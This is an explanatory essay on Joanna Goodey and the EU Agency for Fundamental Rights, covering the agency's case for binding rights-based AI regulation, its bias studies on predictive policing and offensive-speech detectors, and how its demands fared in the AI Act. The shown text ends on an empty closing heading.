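# Joanna Goodey, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and the case for rights-based AI regulation

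## Joanna Goodey, her agency and the EU Charter

Joanna Goodey is a criminologist at the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), an advisory and research body in Vienna. She was formerly its Head of Research, and in 2018 and 2019 she sat on the expert group that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had set up to advise it on artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and international bodies were then publishing many sets of ethical principles for AI, most of them voluntary. Goodey and FRA argued for a rights-based approach, which starts from the fundamental rights that already legally bind public authorities and uses ethics as a supplement. FRA wanted organisations to assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it, public bodies independent of its makers and users to supervise it, and affected people to be able to complain and obtain a remedy. It continued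 to make these demands during the negotiation of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024.

Most of the argument appeared under the agency's name. Goodey seems to have said little publicly about AI in her own name, and the positions in FRA reports are the agency's, whoever drafted them.

### Goodey's career

Her field is crime and its victims. According to FRA's staff page, she studied criminology and human geography, and from the mid-1990s she lectured in criminology and criminal justice, first in the law faculty at Sheffield and then at Leeds. She spent two years as a research fellow at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, advised the International Narcotics Control Board, and was a regular study fellow at the Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg. Her textbook, *Victims and Victimology*, came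 out in 2005. The areas of expertise listed on the page are victims of crime, hate crime, human trafficking and research methods (including surveys), and do not include AI.

Molnar (2026), in *The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights*, describes FRA's distinctive practice of studying rights through social science as well as law. Molnar's examples include an EU-wide survey on violence against women and a report on bias in algorithms. Goodey's career measuring what happens to victims made her a natural fit for the agency, and she could ask the same sort of question about software.

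In 2018 Goodey headed FRA's Freedoms and Justice Department. When she spoke at an OECD conference in 2022, her biography listed her as Head of Research, with AI as part of her work, and said she had chaired the EU Agencies' Network on Scientific Advice in 2019. In September 2026, FRA's staff page listed her as Head of Unit for Justice, Digital and Migration. FRA's *Seconded National Expert* (2026), a vacancy notice for a specialist in data, AI and digitalisation, places the job in that unit, so the agency's AI work appears to be there too and may have moved with her.

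### What the agency may do

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, created FRA by Regulation 168/2007. The agency opened on 1 March 2007 and replaced a smaller Vienna body that had monitored racism and xenophobia since 1997. Its task is to give EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, "assistance and expertise relating to fundamental rights". It collects data, does research, advises on law and policy, and tries to make people aware of their rights.

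The agency cannot hear complaints from individuals or order anyone to do anything. It also cannot rule on whether an EU act is lawful, which is for the Court of Justice of the EU to decide, or on whether a member state has broken EU law, which the Commission can bring before the same court. Molnar puts its staff at about 110 and its 2025 budget at roughly €26.6 million, which places it among the less well-resourced of the EU's justice and home affairs agencies.

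Advice can still shape law. Pollicino and Monti (2026), in *The Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) and the EU's Digital Regulation*, accept that the Court of Justice has final authority over what fundamental rights mean, but point out that someone has to organize the case law into principles before legislators can use it. FRA does much of this work, which involves choosing among readings of the case law. The argument is plausible, though the size of the effect is hard to establish. Pollicino and Monti worked from official documents and did no interviews, so their study does not cover informal influence, which they acknowledge.

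Article 4 is the provision of FRA's founding Regulation that matters most for the AI Act. Article 4(1)(d) allows the agency to publish opinions on "specific thematic topics" on its own initiative. Under Article 4(2), however, its conclusions, opinions and reports may deal with a Commission proposal, or with the positions institutions take during negotiations, "only where a request by the respective institution has been made". FRA can therefore write about algorithms and discrimination whenever it likes, but it must wait for the Commission, the Council or the Parliament to ask before issuing a formal opinion on the wording of a pending bill about algorithms.

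This condition has applied since the agency was founded, and it appears in the European Parliament's summary of the 2007 Regulation. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/555* (2022), the only reform of FRA's mandate so far, rewrote Article 4(2) but kept the condition. According to a recital, the reform was meant to adapt FRA's scope and governance "without changing the objective and the tasks of the Agency". Molnar also finds that FRA's part in lawmaking still depends on requests.

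The reform did widen FRA's remit, which now expressly includes police cooperation and judicial cooperation in criminal matters. Molnar recounts that the agency had previously worked in this area only when an institution asked, because the limits of its mandate were unclear. *FRA's Amended Regulation into Force*, a notice in the European criminal law journal eucrim, identifies the freedom to act there without a request as one of the main changes. The Council adopted the reform in April 2022, when the AI Act, with its rules on police use of AI, had already been under negotiation for a year.

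Until the bill was proposed in April 2021, FRA could publish what it wished on AI and rights. After that, it could still publish research on AI in general, but it needed an invitation to give an opinion on whether a given article of the bill satisfied fundamental rights law.

Despite the restriction, FRA staff supplied evidence and legal analysis directly to Commission departments, Council working parties and the Parliament on a range of files in 2025, according to the *Consolidated Annual Activity Report of the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (2026). Some of this work is informal and leaves few public traces, so FRA's effect on any particular clause is difficult to prove or rule out.

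More recently, the agency has begun writing what it calls legal position papers on measures that politicians are debating but the Commission has not yet proposed, so Article 4(2) does not apply. Molnar counts two, both on migration. One dealt with "return hubs", centres outside the EU for people whom member states have ordered to leave. By the agency's own account, several of the risks it identified in that paper later appeared in the Commission's proposal. The agency began writing these papers too late for the AI Act.

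### The Charter and the test for limiting a right

The standard for all this work is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, in effect the EU's bill of rights. The EU institutions proclaimed it in 2000, but it became legally binding only when the Lisbon Treaty took effect on 1 December 2009. This is why the founding Regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2007/168* (2007), said that FRA was to refer to the Charter "bearing in mind its status".

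The Charter binds the EU's institutions and agencies in everything they do, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. When a national authority acts under purely domestic rules, the Charter does not apply, but the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty of the separate and larger Council of Europe, still do. AI usually has a clear link to EU law because most of the systems that worry people process personal data, which EU law regulates. The Charter affects private companies mostly indirectly, through legislation on matters such as data protection and equal treatment.

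A handful of its rights come up again and again in discussions of AI:

- Articles 7 and 8 protect private life and personal data. Any system that works on records about people engages them.
- Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. A recruitment program that learns from past hiring to mark down women's applications can breach it even if nobody intended that result.
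- Article 41, the right to good administration, includes the duty to give reasons for a decision. An official who cannot explain a risk score will struggle to do so. The article itself mentions only EU bodies, but the Court of Justice holds national authorities to a comparable duty, as a general principle, when they apply EU law.
- Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a court. It is of little use to a person who never learns that software played a part in the decision.

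Few of these rights are absolute. Public authorities limit privacy every day, often with good reason, and Article 52(1) sets the conditions. A limit must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. It must genuinely serve an aim of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which means that no milder measure would achieve the aim and that the gain justifies the intrusion.

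Suppose the police want cameras in a railway station to compare every passing face with a watchlist. This limits the privacy and data protection rights of everyone who walks through, most of whom are not suspected of anything, so each condition applies. A general power to keep order would hardly be a sufficient legal basis. The law would need to specify who can go on the list, for which offences, and how soon the police must delete everyone else's images. Even a detailed law would fail if it left nothing of those rights, and a permanent record of everybody's movements through every public place might come close to that. Finding people wanted for serious violence is clearly a legitimate aim.

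The harder questions concern necessity and proportionality. They include whether officers with photographs, or cameras that run for two hours after a specific tip, could do as well, and how often the software is wrong. If 100,000 people use the station in a day and the system wrongly matches one in a thousand of them, the police will have 100 false alarms that day, perhaps to find one wanted person. If the errors fall mainly on one ethnic group, Article 21 also applies. Using the system for a single afternoon to search for a kidnapped child might satisfy the test, but running it all year to catch pickpockets very probably would not.

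Most of that reasoning depends on facts about the particular system and where it is used. Somebody has to collect those facts, preferably before the cameras are turned on, which is why FRA demands impact assessments.

### The expert group and its 2019 guidelines

The Commission began recruiting its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in March 2018. It planned for up to 30 members and ended with 52, from 28 countries, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Smuha, a lawyer, had coordinated the group at the Commission. The group's main work was two documents: ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and recommendations to governments and EU institutions on policy and investment. In its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, the Commission told future members to build on FRA's work and mentioned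 the agency's project on big data and fundamental rights. The Commission also said that nothing the group produced would bind it to any specific follow-up.

Goodey appears in the member list of the AI HLEG's draft guidelines of December 2018, with "Fundamental Rights Agency" under her name. This does not settle whether she represented the agency, since the list gives an organisation or occupation for every member, including professors. Under the recruitment rules, experts who joined in a personal capacity had to apply and to act independently. The Commission could invite public bodies without a competition, and they then nominated their own representatives. FRA is a public body, so Goodey very probably sat as its representative.

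She was in a small minority in the group. The European Commission (2022) later told the Parliament that its final 50 members included 23 experts from industry, 17 from universities, six from civil society and four from public authorities. The group was to decide by consensus where possible and otherwise by simple majority, and anyone who lost a vote or abstained could have their reasons annexed to the text. Her membership is therefore weak evidence of which passages she wanted or would have written differently.

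The group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on the draft. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They set out four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), drawing on the Charter and international human rights law. From these principles they derive seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability, followed by a list of questions for developers and users. The December draft had treated respect for the law as part of "ethical purpose", but the final version made lawfulness a separate component.

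The Guidelines include some of what FRA wanted. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the European Commission's web page on the document, lists accessible redress under accountability, along with the auditing of algorithms and data. But the Guidelines were voluntary. Smuha writes that the group added practical tools so that signing up to them would not become an "empty PR-exercise", and in July 2020 it issued the final version of its questions as a checklist for developers or users to assess their own systems. Companies did not have to complete it, and a person harmed by a company's system could sue only under whatever law already applied.

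## The argument for binding law over voluntary ethics, 2018 to 2020

Most of the AI strategies and studies that EU governments produced in 2018 were about economic growth. According to FRA's *Fundamental Rights Report 2019*, which reviewed the previous year, several governments mentioned ethics and rights only in passing. A smaller group, including Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom (then still a member), studied the ethics of AI in depth. Denmark was setting up a data ethics council and considering a seal for companies that use data responsibly. Germany wanted "ethics by, in and for design" to become part of a brand, "AI made in Europe". FRA found hardly any work that started from fundamental rights. The main exception was a Utrecht University report requested by the Dutch government, which had not commented on it by the end of 2018.

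FRA responded with a formal opinion advising the member states to put fundamental rights at the heart of their AI strategies. It wrote that ethics "can complement a rights-based approach but should not replace it".

### Why FRA put law first

The argument starts from the fact that rights law already applies to AI. A lender can break discrimination law by using a scoring program, even if no statute mentions AI. In a Finnish case that FRA cites, a credit company rejected an applicant because of a score based partly on language, gender, age and place of residence. The applicant had no payment defaults, and the company had not assessed the applicant's individual ability to pay. The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found multiple discrimination.

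Courts have also worked out the content of rights law over decades, including the Charter's test for limiting a right, and by 2018 national courts were applying comparable rules to algorithms. When the Polish labour ministry used an automated system to profile unemployed people, the Constitutional Tribunal decided that the rules had to be set out in a legal act, not just a minister's ordinance. In France, more than 60 senators asked the Constitutional Council about public authorities that use algorithms to make decisions. The Council allowed the practice on several conditions. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and disclose the main criteria, the person must be able to challenge the decision, and the algorithm may not use sensitive personal data. The authority must also control the system well enough to explain how it reached a result. An official can follow these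 conditions, whereas the principle of "explicability" in the expert group's 2019 guidelines leaves much more open to interpretation.

Law and ethics differ most in how they are enforced. In 2018 a coalition of Dutch civil society organisations sued their government over a program called System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI linked tax, benefit and municipal records for the residents of a chosen postcode and searched them for discrepancies, such as a registered home owner collecting rent benefit. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding effect. If SyRI had breached only a code of ethics, the organisations could have complained publicly, but no court could have intervened.

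Companies choose whether to sign an ethics code, and often which one. FRA adds that the meaning of ethics varies between countries, cultures and fields of use, so rules based only on ethics could differ across the EU. A code also gives people harmed by a company that signed it no right to see a file, obtain a hearing or receive compensation. Some members of the expert group shared these reservations. The European policy manager of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, sat on the group with Goodey. Access Now's statement *Laying down the law on AI* supported the values in the 2019 guidelines but called them only a first step.

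FRA drew the contrast a little too sharply. The guidelines took their principles partly from the Charter, so the two approaches share much of their content. Rights law can also produce varying results, because proportionality depends on the facts and national courts can disagree about similar systems. But the Court of Justice can settle such a disagreement where EU law applies, while nobody has the authority to settle one between two companies' ethics boards.

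### Goodey and O’Flaherty on AI

Goodey appears to have published no statement on AI in her own words. The nearest thing is her appearance on a panel at an OECD conference on 21 February 2022, with an American and an Australian commissioner and a US law professor. OECD's *Discrimination and AI in the workplace* (2022), the session notice, set the panel to discuss whether existing anti-discrimination law is sufficient or governments need new legislation, such as bans on certain uses or compulsory bias audits. The OECD recorded the session but seems not to have published a transcript. FRA contributed *Getting the future right* (2020), its study of how organisations use AI, to the reading list.

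A few months later, in the OECD working paper *Using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace*, Salvi Del Pero, Wyckoff and Vourch (2022) thanked Goodey and some thirty other participants in panels and expert meetings. They concluded that governments must enforce existing legislation effectively and build new policy on it. That is close to FRA's view, but the acknowledgement does not show that the conclusion was also Goodey's.

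In *Protecting Human Rights in the Digital Age*, a speech given in Dublin in September 2023, FRA's then director, Michael O'Flaherty, called ethics inherently subjective, since one person's sense of right need not match another's. He argued that this makes ethics "malleable", which helps to explain why it had dominated the debate. He considered human rights a sturdier basis because they bind states and have courts and monitoring bodies behind them. FRA had worried mainly in 2019 that ethics would mean different things in different countries, while O'Flaherty suspected that people could bend it towards the outcomes they wanted, although he offered no evidence about anyone's motives. Like FRA in 2019, he insisted that ethics and human rights were not in competition and that he did not want to displace ethics.

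### Objections and replies

Rights look more precise to lawyers than to engineers. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination, but it doesn't tell a developer how large a gap between the error rates for women and men is acceptable in a recruitment program. EU law gives no general percentage. O'Flaherty admitted in Dublin that the human rights field had failed to show in concrete terms how its standards apply to AI, a problem that had preoccupied FRA for seven years. He also said that technologists and human rights specialists often fail to understand each other. Law is no less precise than ethics on this point, since "fairness" in an ethics code contains no percentage either, but developers still need guidance written for their kind of system.

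The Charter's limited hold on private companies is a more serious difficulty, because companies drive so much of AI. In *Doing AI the European way*, a speech at the launch of FRA's 2020 report, O'Flaherty (2020) answered that states still have a duty to make rights effective, even when private firms lead the technology. Where states have legislated, people have won cases. The Finnish tribunal ruled against a private lender. Salvi Del Pero and colleagues describe cases under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. Some of these cases forced companies to disclose the data in their systems, and others forced them to reinstate workers dismissed on the basis of an algorithm alone.

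The reply works only where legislation exists. FRA had to cite the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are also voluntary, for a general duty on companies to look for harm to human rights. It noted that the EU was discussing a law to make such checks compulsory.

Courts also tend to act too late. In Dublin, O'Flaherty gave the example of the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities ordered thousands of people to repay large sums after a faulty use of an algorithm, with a heavy bias against ethnic minorities. The Netherlands already had laws on discrimination and data protection, but they did not protect those families soon enough. FRA's answer is partly that a judgment can help people who never went to court, as the SyRI ruling did, but mainly that law can impose duties before anything goes wrong. The GDPR already makes organisations assess the risks of some kinds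 of data processing in advance, and FRA wanted assessments to cover every right. In effect, FRA accepted that enforceable rights are not enough unless someone has the job of checking that they are respected.

Ethics can also cover matters that the law does not. A Danish expert group recommended that companies and authorities adopt data principles with more safeguards than legislation requires. One of O'Flaherty's worries in Dublin was that social solidarity would erode as people increasingly deal with machines. It is hard to say which right a town hall infringes when it replaces its receptionist with a chatbot, but the town may reasonably decide that it wants a person at the desk. FRA's formula allows for this. Voluntary rules also have a practical advantage, according to the OECD's Salvi del Pero, because governments can easily introduce and adjust them as the technology changes. But such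 rules are often unenforceable, so preventing or remedying harm may require both voluntary and binding rules, which is roughly what FRA proposed.

The OECD asked Goodey's panel roughly whether a new AI law is redundant if AI is already subject to the law. FRA's answer is that existing law prohibits certain results but often leaves open who must look for them, at what stage, and what an organisation must tell the person affected. In its 2020 report, FRA asked for safeguards in legislation to protect people against arbitrary interference and to give developers and users certainty, with voluntary schemes as a supplement. Sometimes a right can only be limited if parliament has legislated, as the Polish government found with its profiling of the unemployed. FRA's answer is convincing, but it narrows the claim that AI is already subject to the law, because the rights may be adequate for AI while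 the procedures for applying them are not.

In Dublin, O'Flaherty also addressed the objection that regulation stifles innovation and lets other countries pull ahead. He asked for proof and predicted that trustworthy AI would win in the long run, but gave no proof for his prediction. His better argument was that a law can reserve strict duties for the riskiest uses, put very few on harmless ones, and let developers test solutions under supervision, provided that the tests do not lower the standard of protection.

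### What users of AI told FRA

Much of this debate took place without evidence from organisations that were using AI. In slides from 2024, FRA's David Reichel described the debate as generic and abstract (Reichel, in *AI vs fundamental rights*). In 2018 the agency began a research project on concrete uses of AI, and the project's main result was *Getting the future right*.

FRA's researchers interviewed 91 public officials and company employees about the AI they used, what they knew about the rights involved, and how they assessed and reduced the risks. They also interviewed 10 experts from supervisory bodies, non-governmental organisations and legal practice. According to FRA's press release, the examples came from Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain. The report concentrates on social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising. The systems varied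 widely in complexity and degree of automation.

FRA found that all the users knew data protection was an issue and most realised that AI could discriminate, but many were unsure what data protection and non-discrimination meant in practice. They were less aware that AI might affect human dignity, access to justice or consumer protection, and some said that their own system did not affect fundamental rights. At the launch, O'Flaherty spoke of "naïveté" about the supposed neutrality of technology. He also reported that industry valued efficiency more than any other benefit, and warned that an emphasis on speed lets mistakes through.

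A program can discriminate by gender or ethnic origin even when its data contain neither, because other information can stand in for them. In an AFP story published by Courthouse News, Reichel said that many people think they are safe if their data leave out both. Suppose a benefits office removes ethnic origin from a fraud-detection program but keeps the postcode, and the program flags 10% of claimants in one district and 2% everywhere else. If 60% of a minority's claimants live in that district and only 10% of the majority's do, the program will flag 6.8% of the minority and 2.8% of the majority, making members of the minority more than twice as likely to face an investigation.

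Many organisations had carried out the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires, though in different forms. When organisations examined a system before using it, they concentrated on technical questions and rarely considered effects on fundamental rights. Some interviewees explained that organisations do not assess a system's effect on rights when it does not appear to harm them. This reasoning is circular, since an organisation that knows little about rights is unlikely to recognise such harm without an assessment. Users and regulators also acknowledged that they did not always fully understand the systems.

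These interviews cannot establish how common any of the problems was. About a hundred people in five countries are not a representative sample of European users of AI, and organisations that agree to talk to a fundamental rights agency may be more careful than the rest. FRA asked people about their systems but did not test whether the systems discriminated. The interviewees were users and experts, so the report contains little about how benefit claimants or suspects experience such decisions. Ignorance of rights suggests that harm could go unnoticed, but it does not prove that harm occurred.

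FRA tested algorithms in later research, which O'Flaherty described in Dublin. Its staff built programs to detect hateful language and then varied the wording. One program flagged a sentence expressing hatred of Jews but let it through when staff added the word "love", a flaw that interviews would not have revealed.

### The three demands

*Getting the future right*, a summary by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, lists six calls from FRA to policymakers. They include better guidance on data protection and work to establish whether AI discriminates. Three others, on impact assessment, oversight and redress, became the agency's central demands.

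FRA wanted organisations in both the public and private sectors to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using an AI system. The assessment would cover all rights and take account of how complex and automated the system was and how much harm it could do. Organisations would repeat it during use where appropriate and publish the results as far as possible. FRA wrote only that the EU legislator "should consider" making such assessments mandatory, but O’Flaherty said at the launch that there was a need for mandatory risk assessment.

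The interviews partly support this demand. Organisations did carry out the data protection assessment that the law required, and they seldom looked at other rights unprompted, which is a good reason for compulsion. But the compulsory assessments varied in form, and the attention to technical matters suggests that an organisation can complete the paperwork and still overlook the people affected. FRA also called for funding, training and guidelines, and suggested using existing checklists, including the expert group's voluntary one, which would help organisations meet a binding duty.

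The second demand was for independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise. FRA asked the EU to invest in a more "joined-up" system for holding businesses and public administrations to account. O'Flaherty wanted to strengthen existing institutions, such as equality bodies, data protection authorities and national human rights institutions, so that they could carry out risk assessments or at least monitor them. The proposal had support at the launch conference, which FRA held with the German Presidency of the Council on 14 December 2020. DataEthics.eu's *European AI is Human Made, Fed and Driven* reports that many speakers there proposed new legal obligations, including mandatory impact assessments and stronger oversight bodies. FRA's interviews provide less evidence on this point, because only ten were with outside experts. But people responsible for regulating AI said that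 they do not always understand it, which is a good reason to hire technical staff.

FRA also wanted people to have the information they need to challenge a decision. They must know that an organisation used AI, and the organisation must be able to explain both the system and the decision based on it. O'Flaherty said at the launch that remedies for violations involving AI were little developed and hard to use. In Dublin he said that developers who say nobody can tell how a complex system reaches its results can still describe what they do, how they tested the system and what data they put into it.

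In 2018 French universities began using algorithms to rank applicants under a new national admissions system, Parcoursup, but did not publish the details. After complaints from individuals and elected officials, the Public Defender of Rights began investigating how the system worked. FRA said the secrecy added to suspicions of discrimination. Rejected students had a right to equal treatment, but without the ranking criteria they could not tell whether a university had violated it.

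## The AI Act negotiations, 2021 to 2024

### What the Commission proposed

By the time the Commission published its bill in April 2021, it had accepted FRA's main point that voluntary ethics was not enough. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the bill, compared five options, from a voluntary label for trustworthy AI to binding rules for every AI system. Commission staff expected the label to help fundamental rights only marginally, because it would affect only companies that chose to join. They preferred binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Their evidence included FRA's 2020 report. Pollicino and Monti found that the study also lists FRA among the stakeholders who wanted stronger assessment of risks to fundamental rights.

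The bill left out the fundamental rights impact assessment that FRA had asked for. Suppose a city's benefits office buys a program that scores claims for the risk of fraud. Under the bill, the software company would have had to manage the system's risks, check its training data and document how it worked. The office would mainly have had to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. It would not have had to consider how a wrong score could affect a family on benefits. The bill also gave the family no right to complain to a supervisory authority or to receive an explanation.

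The software company would have checked its own compliance. Commission staff wrote that independent checks would protect fundamental rights better than internal ones. To limit costs, the Commission still chose internal checks for most systems used to make decisions about people, and kept independent checks mainly for AI in product safety components and for remote biometric identification.

FRA's demand for independent oversight fared better. The bill already allowed national bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain documents about high-risk systems and to request technical tests.

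### FRA's advice on the bill

FRA may give a formal opinion on a pending bill only when an EU institution asks, but it commented on the AI Act in its annual reports and research. Its 2021 annual report repeated its calls for impact assessments, independent oversight and effective remedies. In November 2021, the Parliament's special committee on AI scheduled FRA's director, Michael O'Flaherty, to speak about bias, according to FRA's *European Parliament hearing on AI bias*. The committee was preparing a general report on AI and could not amend the bill, so the hearing was a chance to inform members rather than to negotiate.

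In its *Fundamental Rights Report 2022*, FRA called self-assessment "a welcome first step" that needed effective oversight by independent bodies with enough money and expertise in fundamental rights. Self-assessment will not reveal that a benefits office's software wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another if neither the office nor the software company thinks to compare errors between groups.

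The 2023 report warned legislators against narrowing the definition of AI. The Commission's definition covered statistical methods and hand-written logic as well as machine learning. Some members of the Parliament wanted a narrower definition. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed leaving out certain static algorithms, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*.

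A benefits office could score claims with a points table written by its own officials. A claimant loses the same money whether a wrong score comes from that table or from machine learning. FRA largely lost on this point, because the final Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and a recital excludes those that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The points table would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although data protection and discrimination law would still apply to it.

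### The tests in *Bias in Algorithms*

FRA's most substantial contribution during the negotiations was a set of experiments on predictive policing and offensive speech detection, published in *Bias in Algorithms* (2022). The report begins with the Dutch welfare scandal, in which algorithms wrongly labelled about 26,000 parents as fraudsters.

The policing study examined feedback loops, in which a program's predictions influence the data it later learns from. They can also arise in the benefits office. Suppose 2% of claims are fraudulent in both of a city's districts, but investigators check 800 claims in one and 200 in the other. They will find about 16 frauds in the first district and four in the second. A program that counts only detected frauds will rate the first district as four times worse. If the office then sends all its investigators there, it will never find out that the fraud rates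 are the same.

FRA simulated this with invented crimes in a fictitious city. A program allocated patrols using police records, which included crimes that officers saw and crimes that victims reported. The researchers assumed that the police recorded a third of all crimes and that a patrol made detection five times as likely.

In one simulation, two districts had equal crime, but one began with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. When FRA allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the unequal split persisted. When it used naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, all the patrols were in one district after about 40 weeks. Even when the patrols started out equally divided, they all eventually ended up in one district. Which district got them was a matter of chance, and in ten runs each got them five times.

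A larger simulation had 25 neighbourhoods with the same true crime rate, but past records showed more crime in five of them. After a simulated year, the program's estimates had risen further for those five and fallen for the others. FRA found that a mathematical limit on extreme predictions reduced this effect, as did higher rates of crime reporting. But if victims in one district were more than twice as likely to go to the police as victims elsewhere, that district could receive most of the patrols even though it had slightly less crime.

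These results show how a feedback loop can form, but not how often one does in real police forces. FRA used simulated data and left out the officers who would question a strange prediction, and it acknowledged both limits. It also pointed out that fraud prediction uses the same kinds of models, so the mechanism is still relevant to welfare benefits.

For the speech study, FRA built three detectors for each of three languages (English, German and Italian), ranging from a simple word-based model to one adapted from an existing language model. It trained them on social media posts that people had labelled as offensive or not, including more than 90,000 in English. It then inserted different group names into otherwise identical invented sentences and collected over 110,000 predictions.

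The English detectors wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless sentences that contained terms for Muslims, 51% of those with terms for gay people and 38% of those with terms for Jews. On average they gave "I am Christian" a 5% probability of being offensive and "I am Muslim" 72%. Two of the English detectors gave "I am Jewish" a probability below 10%, but the one based on an existing language model gave it 86%. Using a ready-made component can therefore introduce bias, even if an organisation's own data are sound.

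Most commercial detectors were closed to outsiders, so FRA built its own, and its percentages do not describe any product on the market. Language models have also improved greatly since 2022. A wrong flag does not necessarily lead to discrimination, because a human reviewer may correct it. The study still shows that a buyer cannot assume, without testing it, that a system treats groups equally.

FRA asked legislators to make regular assessments compulsory for both providers and users of high-risk systems. It also supported a clause allowing the use of sensitive data to detect bias, with safeguards, because an organisation can hardly compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them. The legislators kept the clause, but the version they adopted in 2024 gave this permission only to providers, such as software companies, and not to users, such as benefits offices.

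FRA published the study on 8 December 2022 (Pingen, 2023, *FRA Report on Use of AI in Predictive Policing*). Two days earlier, the governments in the Council had agreed a position on the bill that did not include a FRIA. The study could still inform the Parliament, which did not adopt its position until June 2023.

### How the impact assessment entered the Act

The Parliament added the fundamental rights impact assessment to the text after campaigners had asked for it. ECNL, a group that works on law affecting civil society organisations, proposed wording on impact assessments in *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* in April 2022. In *EU AI Act must have a standardised methodology for impact assessments*, it argued that an assessment before deployment would help users with accountability and possible liability, and pointed to an existing Dutch model.

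On 30 June 2022 the two committees in charge of the bill debated some 3,000 amendments. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist and one of the two members leading the work, called the rights assessment a crucial point missing from the Commission's proposal. Agence Europe reported that several political groups agreed.

The Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required a FRIA from almost every deployer of a high-risk system, public or private. A deployer that could not find a way to reduce the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. Larger organisations would also have had to notify the supervisory authority and, as far as possible, involve representatives of the people affected.

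Critics objected that the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) duplicated the data protection impact assessment. The objection had some merit, because the GDPR requires the data protection assessment to consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms", not only to their privacy. In a legal opinion, the data rights consultancy AWO (2023) replied that the FRIA would add real protection, and that organisations could handle any overlap by doing the two assessments together. The Parliament's text already provided for this.

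AWO's reply is persuasive mainly because FRA's interviews had shown that organisations often completed the data protection assessment without considering other rights. The benefits office might carefully record its legal basis for using tax data and how long it keeps the data, but never ask how a family will pay the rent if a false alarm stops its benefits. Better enforcement of the GDPR might also have prompted that question, but a separate duty makes it harder to overlook.

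The Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023. They kept the fundamental rights impact assessment but dropped the general duty on private deployers to carry one out, and the duty not to use a system whose risks could not be reduced. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, credits the assessment to the Parliament. In Mantelero's view, the Commission had emphasised fundamental rights without building them adequately into its scheme, and the final Act still gives them limited attention because it is mainly a product safety law.

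### FRA's demands and the final Act

The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or whether to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. This includes fraud scores that feed into such decisions. The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile individuals, as fraud scoring does.

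Under Article 27, the benefits office must complete a FRIA before it first uses the system. It has to describe:

- how it will use the scores in its work, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they may suffer;
- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the office will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

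The office can build on its data protection assessment where the two overlap, and must update the FRIA if it thinks the facts have changed. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which checks compliance with the Act, and puts a summary in a public EU database. The public summary comes close to the publication FRA wanted. But the office does not have to get the authority's approval for the assessment or consult claimants.

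The main gap is in the private sector. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, explains that the duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring and certain kinds of insurance. An ordinary company that uses a high-risk system to select job applicants is exempt, as are operators of critical infrastructure. FRA had wanted both the public and private sectors to make the assessment.

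Article 77 largely preserves the Commission's proposal on oversight. If claimants tell the national equality body that the office investigates immigrants more often, the body can demand the documents that the Act requires the company and the office to keep, provided it needs them to do its job. If the documents do not settle the question, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. These powers are useful to a body that might otherwise see only individual complaints. But Article 77 provides no money for experts and no new power to stop the system, and the software company still certifies its own product. FRA's warning about self-assessment therefore led to more checks after a system is in use, but not to independent approval beforehand.

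The Parliament secured two rights of redress that were missing from the Commission's bill. One, in Article 85, allows anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act to complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a ruling or compensation. The Parliament also wanted people to be able to go to court if the authority failed to deal with their complaint, but the negotiators dropped this proposal.

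Article 86 gives a right to an explanation. If the office stops a claimant's payments on the basis of a fraud score, it must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to what FRA had wanted in 2020. But the right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A claimant whom the system only selects for investigation may not qualify, even if the investigation is long and stressful. Other EU law may also limit the right or already provide it. Separately, the office must tell claimants that it uses the system, because few would otherwise know to ask for an explanation.

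Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, had warned that collective redress under consumer law could not deal adequately with violations of fundamental rights by AI. For example, claimants at the benefits office are not consumers buying from a business, so a collective consumer action would do little to help them.

### FRA's influence on the Act

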